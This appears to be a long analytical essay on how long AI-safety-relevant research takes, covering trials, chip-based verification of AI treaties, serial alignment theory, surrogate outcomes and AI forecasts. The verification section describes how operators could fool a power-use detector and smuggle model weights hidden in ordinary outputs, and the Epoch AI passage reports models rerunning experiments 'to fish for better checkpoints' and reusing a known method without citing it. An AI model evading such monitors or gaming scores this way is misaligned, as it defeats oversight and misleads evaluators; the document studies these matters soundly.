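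A planner can estimate what a more decisive trial would take. Detecting a 12% reduction requires about 1,920 infections. If residents average 0.6 infections a year, that means following 3,200 people for a year. But people in one home infect each other, so their results are not independent, and a trial that assigns whole homes needs more people. The usual correction multiplies the number by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

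where m is the number of people in each home and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 people per home and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. The trial then needs some 9,500 residents in 95 homes. Adding homes is much more useful here than adding residents to the same homes, and with enough money the trial could still finish in a year. It could not finish in three months, because it has to include a winter.

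Long-term safety takes longer to establish. *Evaluating GUV* (DiLouie, 2025) describes field evaluations of 15 ultraviolet installations that covered effectiveness, exposure safety, energy use and user acceptance. Inspectors can measure in one visit how much light reaches people's eyes. But to learn whether a decade of such exposure damages eyes or skin, researchers have to follow people for a decade, however many they enrol. Even a harm that appears quickly is hard to detect if it is rare. If it affects one person in 10,000 each year, a study needs about 30,000 person-years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

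A machine can measure in minutes how well a respirator filters particles, but the respirator's value in a pandemic also depends on whether people wear it for a full shift, fit it properly and keep it in good condition. The ResPECT trial compared N95 respirators with medical masks among American outpatient staff and found no clear difference in confirmed influenza. It ran for 12 weeks in each of four winters between 2011 and 2015, so 48 weeks of observation took nearly four years. A trial with more clinics could have recorded the same number of infections in one winter, but it could not have shown how well a reusable respirator seals after three years of use.

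AI can take over most of the design and analysis for both defences, and more funding can let trials study more buildings instead of running for more winters. The trials still need at least one season of infections, plus the years it takes to observe slow harm or wear.

### Hardware for verifying AI agreements

Governments that agree to limit the training of dangerous AI will want to check that the others are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These need relatively little preparation. The other three rely on security features inside AI chips, taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round these technical methods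 until much more research is done. They recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which specialists try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

By late 2026 researchers had got as far as laboratory experiments and detailed designs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current for 23.4 hours while it was idle, running a model or training one. A detector trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated forbidden training with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training, typically within 3 seconds.

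In the experiment, the detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, detectors on 100,000 chips would send inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a full-scale system would have to combine readings or be much more accurate. A dishonest operator could also defeat the detector by secretly training a model while the detector was learning what permitted work looks like.

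In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a short fingerprint of all the data that passes. An inspector can later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a trusted facility check it against the work the operator declared. The team expects a few engineers to build a demonstration device in a few months. The team's simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000, though other equipment already processes traffic at that speed. A harder problem is that operators could hide information in an AI's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a large data centre in under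 three days.

Features built into chips are less developed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for a treaty are among the least mature. For example, meters that count a chip's calculations are plausible but have no working prototype. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), who include Chinese and Western researchers, also conclude that verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

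The remaining steps depend on each other, and AI can help with some much more than others. The chip estimates in this table come from Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), and the last row draws on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Remaining step | Estimated time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Build a demonstration of the gateway device | a few months | mostly labour |
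| Attack and revise it | depends on the number of rounds | labour, then waiting for new hardware |
| Add security features to all leading chip designs | 1 to 4 years | labour and manufacturing |
| Wait for the new chips to displace older ones | 2.7 to 3.9 years | chip production |
| Build a data centre that rival states both trust | possibly years | construction and collaboration |

Suppose each version of a device takes three months to manufacture and two months to attack. Three rounds take 15 months, even if AI completes every redesign overnight. More attackers would find more flaws in each round and might save a round, but they can't attack the third version until it has been made. Engineers can often fix software within days, but a flaw in the silicon may require a new chip.

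Attackers may also find flaws long after a product goes on sale. Ansari points to the weaknesses repeatedly found in SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors. A security device is trustworthy partly because capable people have tried for a long time to break it. AI could do much of that testing sooner, though physical attacks still need a laboratory and real chips. Ansari argues that evading the device should cost companies more than obeying the rules, and that a state that tampers with its own chips should leave evidence for inspectors to find. The device can meet both standards without being unbreakable.

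Installing the security feature across the world's AI chips takes years because old chips keep working. If the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has the feature, chips without it still provide 40% of the total after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Faster chip production or early scrapping of old chips would lower these shares, but more researchers would not.

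Petrie and Aarne's two estimates for chips total 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins active work. They wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, because developers may still be using data centres built between 2025 and 2030 when much more powerful AI arrives. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would finish replacing older chips in the second half of 2030 at the earliest. AI might remove much of the design time, but replacing the chips would still take 2.7 to 3.9 years, longer than a two-year deferral window. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends starting development as soon as possible, while accepting that early versions may be less secure.

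Delay could also make the chips harder to introduce. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a small number of governments can require changes to them. Ansari warns that this concentration may fade in roughly the time it takes to develop the chips.

Equipment can be added to existing data centres without waiting for their hardware to be replaced. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the part that connects each chip to the network with a secure version, or plugging a monitoring device into a spare slot. Such additions are easier for an attacker to disconnect, and someone still has to manufacture and fit them. Until they are ready, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert.

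## Theoretical work that must be done in sequence

Some alignment researchers believe that certain purely intellectual work has a minimum duration, as the physical processes in trials and chip factories do. If they are right, a planner can't assume that more labour will speed up all theoretical work, and may have to start early on some questions that look safe to postpone because they need only thought.

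### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the claim with invented numbers. Suppose researchers need 1,000 person-years of work to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They can split 900 of those into separate five-year pieces and, with enough people, do them all at the same time. The other 100 form four parts of 25 years each. These can also run in parallel, but each takes at least 25 years because every step in it depends on the one before.

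Forty people could finish everything in 25 years. Four would work on the long parts, and the other 36 would each complete five of the short pieces, one after another. A team of 184 would finish the short pieces in five years, but the long parts would still take 25 years, no matter how many more people joined.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves only 24, so alignment comes too late even if the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. Soares uses this example to argue against researchers who justify making AI more capable by saying that their work helps alignment even more. Soares thinks they are using up scarce serial time on work that more people could have done in parallel.

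Losing two years causes failure here only because AGI arrives so close to the 25-year minimum. If AGI were 40 years away, researchers would still finish 13 years early, and if it were 20 years away, they would fail even without the loss. The loss changes the outcome only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now. Someone who expected AGI within the next 50 years, and considered each year equally likely, would put the chance of this at 4%. That is a large risk if failure means catastrophe, but a planner can weigh it against the project's benefits. Soares's actual view is more complicated than this toy model, though it also treats serial time as a key resource.

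Soares's examples of slow thinking are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Advances like these seem to need someone to withdraw for several years and rework the basic concepts. Fields also tend to develop around concepts that are slightly wrong. Replacing them can take a new generation that has learned enough to understand the problem and is young enough to try a different approach. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a huge field would struggle to complete them in five years.

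Other alignment work is easier to divide. Thousands of people could study the behaviour of the same AI system at once. As a rule of thumb, Soares expects work to be more parallel when it is close to observing current systems, and more serial when it needs a new theoretical framework. Once a framework exists, many engineers can build on it together.

### Christiano's view of faster AI progress

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano put much less weight on lost years in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). When Wiblin asked what would happen if all AI progress, including safety research, went 20% faster, Christiano thought it would make little difference to alignment because it would mostly bring everything forward together. He still advised people who care about the long term to be choosy about which problems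 they work on, since the average AI project brings both the dangers and the remedies closer.

Christiano gave this interview before Soares published the toy model, and did not discuss whether the work could be done in parallel. In the model, the disagreement depends on whether the long parts speed up along with everything else. If everything goes 20% faster, AGI arrives after 21.7 years instead of 26, and the long parts take 20.8 years instead of 25, so alignment is still ready in time. If the long parts don't speed up, they finish more than three years too late. Hiring more researchers would not speed them up, but better AI research tools might.

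Christiano accepted that faster progress has a drawback. When Wiblin and Christiano discussed whether people who care about the long term should take ordinary AI jobs, Christiano imagined a field with twice as many people, half of whom cared about the long term. Christiano thought this would be a good trade even though it would leave less time to think about alignment. Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) records a similar judgement from an earlier conversation. Christiano thought other considerations offset the possibility that faster progress would leave society less prepared for advanced AI.

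Bensinger (2019) reposted part of the 80,000 Hours interview in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* and disagreed with Christiano, saying that a general speed-up would be bad news. Bensinger also disagreed with Christiano's view that there was a reasonably good chance everything would be fine without any special effort by people focused on the long term. Someone who expects alignment to succeed only narrowly, if at all, has more reason to worry about losing two years.

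### Researchers who do not stack

Soares also argues that today's leading alignment researchers don't "stack", which would mean that a team four times as large finished in about a quarter of the time. They don't because each newcomer able to lead research starts a new programme instead of speeding up an existing one. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early alignment researcher, don't speed up each other's work, and a third, John Wentworth, doesn't speed up either of them. Assistants and good support might make one leader about twice as fast. Soares has tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pursue one direction together, and none worked, but he allows that someone else might succeed.

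Soares's explanation is that researchers need an intuition to guide them through the very many possible directions. Two people rarely have the same intuition. If every programme took exactly 30 years to succeed, a hundred programmes would produce the first solution no sooner than one.

Real programmes vary in length, so newcomers shorten the wait at least a little, as Soares acknowledges. They could shorten it a lot. Suppose a programme is equally likely to take any length of time from 10 to 50 years, and n independent programmes start together. On average, the first success comes after

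10 + 40/(n + 1) years

A single programme takes 30 years on average to succeed. Running three in parallel reduces the average wait for the first success to 20 years, and running seven reduces it to 15, but no number of programmes brings the wait below 10 years. The calculation assumes that people recognise the successful programme when it finishes, which is doubtful in a field whose leaders disagree about what a solution would look like.

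A thousand copies of one AI model might work together on a single research programme more easily than people do, because they have the same training. For the same reason, they may all miss an idea that someone with different intuitions would have had.

### How long the sequence might be

Ord makes a more cautious case for starting early. In the 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that introduced the idea of nearsightedness, Ord compares deep research to a skyscraper, whose builders must finish the structure of one storey before starting the next. If research has to pass through many stages, starting sooner avoids crowding people onto the problem near the deadline, when each extra person adds less.

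Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in the essay. He didn't know how many years ahead the work had to start, though examples from business suggested a couple at most. He was also unsure whether the gain from starting early would outweigh the effort lost to working on the wrong problem. Business projects mostly apply known methods, so they may be a poor guide to how long it takes to find new concepts.

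The estimates differ widely, and none of them comes from measuring alignment research. Soares calls 25 years fairly fast for the kind of rethinking that alignment may need. Christiano has suggested that cleanly stated algorithmic problems are usually either solvable within 10 years or provably impossible. A question that needs two years of sequential thought can be left until much later than one that needs 25.

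### Why thinking takes time

Theoretical work can be sequential because one result depends on another. A mathematician who needs a lemma can't complete the proof without it, but can assume the lemma is true and work on later steps. For example, mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. If such an assumption turns out to be false, much of the work that relied on it is lost.

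Learning causes a separate delay. One person has to know much of a field to see how its parts fit together. Learning that much takes years, and educating a new generation of researchers takes even longer. AI models learn much of the published literature during training, and a developer can then copy the trained model without repeating the training.

Theory sometimes also has to wait for experiments. Faster thinking doesn't shorten an experiment, although better thinking may reduce the number of experiments.

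Suppose one of Soares's 25-year parts divides as follows. The breakdown is invented.

| Cause of delay | Years for a person | Years with ten times as many people | Years for an AI that thinks and learns ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that depend on each other | 12 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Learning the field | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Waiting for experiments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 5.2 |

An AI that thought and learned a hundred times as fast would take 3.2 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments. The 25-year figure may therefore reflect human minds and careers more than the problem of alignment. New generations of scientists arrive slowly because people take decades to grow up and retire.

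Postponing the theory is still risky. If all 25 years consist of thinking and strong AI arrives one year before anyone needs the answer, it has to think 25 times as fast as a person, or 50 times as fast if it arrives only six months before. Even at those speeds, there would be no time left for people to take up the answer.

Fast thinking may also shorten the deferral window. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Christiano considered a world where clever ideas alone could drive AI progress very quickly. Less time would then pass between when AI starts to help with alignment and when leaving alignment unsolved is catastrophic.

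### AI proofs of famous conjectures

Mathematics is a good test of whether a problem that has occupied people for generations must also take AI a long time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checking programs had confirmed it.

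Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that the problem had been open for 167 years. Yet the last advances came close together. A month earlier, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had covered an AI proof of a weaker version, and human experts had worked through that proof. Progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was similarly quick. OpenAI released a solution in September, and Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on 20 November, as Williams also reports.

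These results are strong evidence that the time people have spent on a problem doesn't set a minimum for how long it takes to solve. They are weaker evidence that a whole field's progress can be compressed into less time, because Claude started from the mathematics that people had developed since 1859, including much of the work inspired by the hypothesis itself. The proof's length also doesn't measure how many of its steps had to come one after another. Mathematicians still have to absorb the proof, which is a separate delay.

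Exact checking is especially helpful for long arguments because it stops errors from building up. Suppose an AI gets each step of a 20-step argument right 90% of the time. Without checks, the whole argument is right only 12% of the time. If a program checks each step and the AI retries each one it gets wrong, the AI needs about 22 attempts at individual steps, on average, to complete the argument.

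Alignment theory often lacks the kind of check that Lean provides for mathematical proofs. The Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely in the nineteenth century, whereas the parts of alignment research that Soares considers slow consist largely of finding the right concepts. If someone has described both a system and a definition of "aligned" in mathematical terms, Lean can confirm that the system satisfies the definition, but not that the definition captures what people want.

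### Research without an exact check

Epoch AI's October 2026 test came closer to this kind of research, because the models had to find an idea as well as carry it out. Without internet access, they had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-invented technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

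Knowing the human method did not close the gap for the two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several poor results. When researchers supplied the paper's text, the score still fell short of the original. Slow conceptual thinking therefore can't fully explain the gap, because the models also had trouble implementing an idea that someone else had already found.

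Models could raise their score on Epoch AI's task by luck if they repeated their experiments. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). By contrast, rerunning a Lean checker on a faulty proof would not make the proof pass.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had no score to optimize. The researchers gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In a companion article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls this an unresolved bottleneck but leaves open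 whether it lies on the critical path of AI development. Better AI might come mostly from measurable improvements, but a theory of alignment seems harder to reach that way.

One training method and two papers are a small sample, and models keep improving. For now, a planner can reasonably assume a large speed-up for theory that a computer can check exactly, but should assume only a modest one for choosing concepts and questions.

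### Starting work that AI can continue

Researchers can divide a theoretical project the same way, starting with the part that AI speeds up least and leaving the rest until strong AI arrives. Suppose a theory needs three years of human work to find good definitions, followed by proofs that would take people ten years. Suppose also that strong AI will arrive in three years, one year before a decision is due, and that it will double the speed of the first part and make the proofs 20 times as fast.

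If nobody starts until the AI arrives, the definitions take 18 months and the proofs another six, so the theory is a year late. If a small team starts now, the definitions are ready when the AI arrives. The AI then does the proofs in six months instead of the ten years they would take the team by hand, which leaves six months for uptake.

For the handover to work, the team needs to leave more than finished papers. It would help to leave a precise statement of the problem, worked examples, a record of which approaches failed and why, and tests that a good answer should pass. Each new test also makes later work easier to check, so researchers can use AI for more of it. Projects that are mainly engineering can wait, because AI agents already do engineering well.

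Someone also has to choose to continue the work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge the results. If a company's leaders see no value in a line of theory, they may never assign AI agents to it. Early researchers may therefore need to spend time explaining how their theory would make AI safer and building a reputation with the people who will allocate the computing power.

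Some researchers think this worry is overstated. Several companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outsiders can continue a programme themselves if they learn to direct AI researchers well. Others reply that companies may keep their strongest models and most of their computing power for their own research. If progress accelerates, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable. Customers can also lose access suddenly, as they did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A team that relies on outside access would be wise to arrange it in advance with more than one company.

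Any single direction started now may be wrong, and a larger team might not finish it much sooner, because leading researchers' contributions rarely add up when they work together. Several small teams with different approaches would be a better use of the same money. Soares favours a larger network of researchers in agent foundations, which studies goals and reasoning in the abstract, though he expects it probably won't work. Such teams are cheap compared with physical trials. At $300,000 per researcher per year, five teams of three would cost $13.5M over three years.

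## Ways to shorten slow studies, and what each gives up

When a study's fixed time is too long for the deferral window, researchers can sometimes replace part of the wait with an assumption. They can measure an early outcome instead of a late one, use AI models in place of participants, run phases at the same time, or study something that has already happened. It is usually easy to work out how much time this saves but harder to tell whether the assumption holds, and a false assumption can produce a wrong answer that looks precise.

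### The surrogate index

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that researchers use in place of a later outcome that would take too long to observe. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure tumour size instead of waiting to count deaths. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome.

Their method needs two sets of data. One is an experiment that has measured the early outcomes but hasn't run long enough to measure the late one. The other covers people whose early and late outcomes are both on record, whether or not they had the treatment. Researchers use these older records to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one. They then predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment and compare the average prediction in the two groups. In the simplest version,

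estimated late effect = b₁ × (effect on measure 1) + b₂ × (effect on measure 2) + …

Each b is the change in the late outcome that goes with a one-unit rise in that early measure, according to the older records.

Suppose a trial of an AI companion has run for three months, and researchers want to know its effect on loneliness after three years. In older records, each extra point of loneliness at three months is associated with 0.5 more points at three years, and each extra weekly hour with friends is associated with 2 fewer points. If the companion raises early loneliness by 2 points and reduces time with friends by half an hour a week, the index predicts that loneliness at three years will be 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 points higher.

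This is correct only if the companion affects later loneliness entirely through the two early measures, an assumption called surrogacy. If the companion also makes people slowly worse at handling disagreements, and this adds 3 points by the third year, the true effect is 5 points. The three-month data would look the same either way. The method also assumes that early measures predict the late outcome the same way in both sets of data, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability.

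They tested the method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, with nine years of records on 5,445 people. They set aside Riverside's late outcomes and used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to predict them. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
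|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate within 0.3 points of the programme's actual long-term effect, seven and a half years before that effect could be measured. The early effect alone was nearly twice the long-term one, because the programme's benefit faded.

With one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3. A researcher would have been confident in a figure about a sixth of the true one, because a standard error accounts for chance but not for a false assumption. With three or fewer quarters of data, being in the programme still predicted later employment after Athey and colleagues had accounted for the early outcomes, so surrogacy did not hold. They could check this because they had the full records, which a team still waiting for its late outcomes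 does not have.

Surrogate indexes may also tend to underestimate effects. In nine long-running trials in development economics, they underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably because the early measures missed some of the ways the treatments worked. If they underestimate harms too, a harmful product will tend to look safer than it is.

The Riverside index saved so much time only because someone had already followed people at the other sites for nine years. There are no nine-year records of people who use today's AI companions. Researchers could use older studies of loneliness instead, but comparability would be harder to believe, since loneliness may develop differently in someone who talks to a chatbot every evening. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indexes that have matched real long-term results in several studies.

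### The CAST heart-drug trial

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure and still worsen the outcome that the measure stands in for. In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), patients first tried the drugs, and researchers randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. Treatment had therefore already succeeded in all of them, judged by the surrogate outcome. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as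 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism for the deaths. Flecainide slows the electrical signal through the heart. In muscle that is short of blood, the slowed signal can circle back and start a dangerous rhythm. The drugs could therefore kill through a process unrelated to the extra beats they suppressed. Recording the heartbeats of ten times as many patients would have confirmed the suppression without revealing the harm, which only counting deaths could show.

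Karakasis and colleagues also think doctors applied the result too widely. Most patients in CAST had recently had a heart attack, and many had weakened hearts. The finding still stands for such patients, but doctors had little direct evidence for extending it to other kinds of heart disease. A surrogate that fails in one group therefore needs testing in another group before anyone relies on it or rejects it there.

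### Short experiments at online platforms

Online platforms have compared many short experiments with longer ones. At a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most agreed that an effect rarely switches between good and bad over time (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026). In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that for Netflix, faster testing was worth some lost reliability. This makes sense for a company that runs many tests and can undo a bad change, but a regulator making a single decision that is hard to reverse has much more to lose from an error.

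The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. A Pinterest notification feature initially raised daily use by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effect of extra advertising after a year could be more than double the effect at two months.

Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see. Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, who were slightly more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, and watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. A chatbot that flatters its users probably has more in common with clickbait than with a typical website change, so the low overall rate of reversals gives little reason to trust short studies of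 AI companions.

A surrogate can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once people try to improve it. If a company judges changes by how many users return on the seventh day, a team can raise that number by sending everyone a notification every seven days, whether or not users stay longer. Surrogates learned from one type of product change can also mislead when a company applies them to another.

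Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires some long experiments, though even a few help a great deal. Surrogates can therefore reduce the number of long studies a field needs, but the first ones still have to start early.

### AI forecasts of experiments

Researchers can also ask an AI model to predict what people would do, instead of measuring them early. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

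A model's predictions can correlate perfectly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three treatments have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. In a commentary on the version later published in *Nature*, Bickley notes that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with human ones was more accurate than either alone.

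Newer models also predict the size of effects well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics studies and asked how large each effect would be. To keep models from remembering the answers, Vivalt used results released after each model's training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers.

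For a task that 5% of people can do, one standard deviation is about 22 percentage points, so an error of 0.053 standard deviations is a little over 1 point. If forecasts of human uplift studies were as accurate, they could usually tell whether the share would rise to 10% or stay at 5%. A forecast also takes minutes, compared with months for a trial.

But uplift studies may be harder to forecast. Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to predict, and could find a close enough published result for only about a tenth of the original questions. Astra missed some effects by a wide margin, which made its average error, 0.098, nearly twice its median error. Human forecasters expected AI to provide a clear benefit in Active Site's trial, but the trial did not find one.

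The models' uncertainty estimates were fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the range contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors also tended to be larger when the range was wider. A planner could therefore run real trials on the questions where the range is wide and a different answer would change the decision.

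### Digital twins of individuals

A digital twin is a model's imitation of a particular person, based on that person's earlier answers. If twins were accurate, researchers could enrol people once and then put new questions to their twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises earlier results in which twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a general social survey. A score of 1 would mean that twins match people's answers as well as people match their own when asked again. Twins built only from facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. On economic games, where people act instead of giving an opinion, the published score was 0.66.

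Raw accuracy can make digital twins look better than they are. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins given detailed personal data had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, so a study of twins could easily miss a small group who react unusually badly to a product.

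Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong treatment effect (see *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, 2026). Suppose real people average 50 points without a treatment and 52 with it, and simulated people average 49 and 54. Each simulated average is within 2 points of the real one, but the simulated effect is 5 points instead of 2.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a language model on 2.9 million human answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, its predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the original model's did. This improvement depended on data from experiments already run with people.

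Simulation can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine AI predictions with human answers so that the human data correct the model's errors. In the best case, predictions that correlate at ρ with people's real outcomes reduce the number of people needed by a fraction ρ². A group of 430 would shrink only to about 413 with a correlation of 0.2, but to about 220 with a correlation of 0.7.

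### Using AI to predict the effects of AI

Models learn from records of what people have already done, so they should predict best when a new experiment resembles old ones. Bickley expects simulated respondents to do worse on emerging issues and for groups with little presence in online data. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes earlier research that found models had blind spots when predicting the results of field experiments involving gender, ethnicity or social norms. Few people have yet grown up with an AI companion or spent ten years working with AI agents, so models have few records of either to learn from.

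Long exposure is also hard to simulate. When a model simulates someone who has used a chatbot for a year, it writes what such a person might say, without going through a year of forming habits or losing unused skills. Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations had effects that one conversation did not. Predicting this with a model would require knowing how the effect builds up, which is what the study was meant to find out.

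When a study is about AI's effects, the model may also reproduce the mistaken expectations of the people whose writing it was trained on. A model trained on what programmers were writing in early 2025 would probably have predicted that AI would speed up the developers in METR's first trial, which is what the developers wrongly expected too. A company might also be tempted to accept its own model's forecast that its product is harmless. Using another company's model helps less than it seems to, because both models were trained on much of the same text.

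Researchers can check forecasts by recording them in advance and testing a random selection on people. Suppose a model forecasts 20 effects, each with an 80% range, and researchers run trials of five. If the ranges are right, three or more of the five results will fall outside them only about 6% of the time. If that happens, they should stop relying on the other 15 forecasts. However, this check still takes three years for an effect that takes three years to appear.

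### Overlapping phases

Researchers can save time without changing what they measure by starting one phase before the previous one ends, as Moderna did when it expanded vaccine production during its trials. If an eight-week trial starts halfway through an eight-week pilot instead of after it, the team finishes in week 12 rather than week 16.

This assumes that the rest of the pilot won't reveal a serious flaw. If it does, the team has to discard the trial's first four weeks of data, start again in week 8 and finish in week 16, as it would have without overlapping. Overlapping is therefore never slower in this example, but a flaw wastes four weeks of participants' time and the team's money. With a 30% chance of a flaw, the team finishes after 13.2 weeks on average.

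When suitable people are scarce, participants matter more than money, because a team that has used up its experts on a flawed version may not find enough new ones. Overlapping is also riskier when the early phase exists to protect people, since a team shouldn't give thousands of people a new drug before it knows whether the first few dozen were harmed.

### Standing trials

A standing trial keeps its staff, approvals and comparison group in place and adds new treatments as they appear. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design during the COVID-19 pandemic to test several treatments against usual care. About three months after the first patient enrolled, its investigators announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives.

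Sharing a comparison group also reduces the number of participants needed. With 430 people per group, testing four AI models in separate trials, each comparing one model with no AI, takes 3,440 people. A single trial with one shared no-AI group takes 2,150. However, the comparison group has to be recent, or the estimated effect of AI will also include the effects of changes in people and ordinary software.

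The account of Active Site's trial for METR proposes running in-depth AI-biology trials about every six months, and more often later. Companies would still use quick written tests for each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models came out. Most costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place.

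Suppose sessions last eight weeks and analysis takes three. With a large trial every 26 weeks, a model released just before a trial starts has a result after 11 weeks, but one released just after has to wait 37. A continuous trial could start on any new model at once. If it enrolled 40 people a week and gave half of them the new model, it would take about 18 weeks to detect a rise from 5% to 15%, which needs 140 people per group, and about 33 weeks to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, which needs 430.

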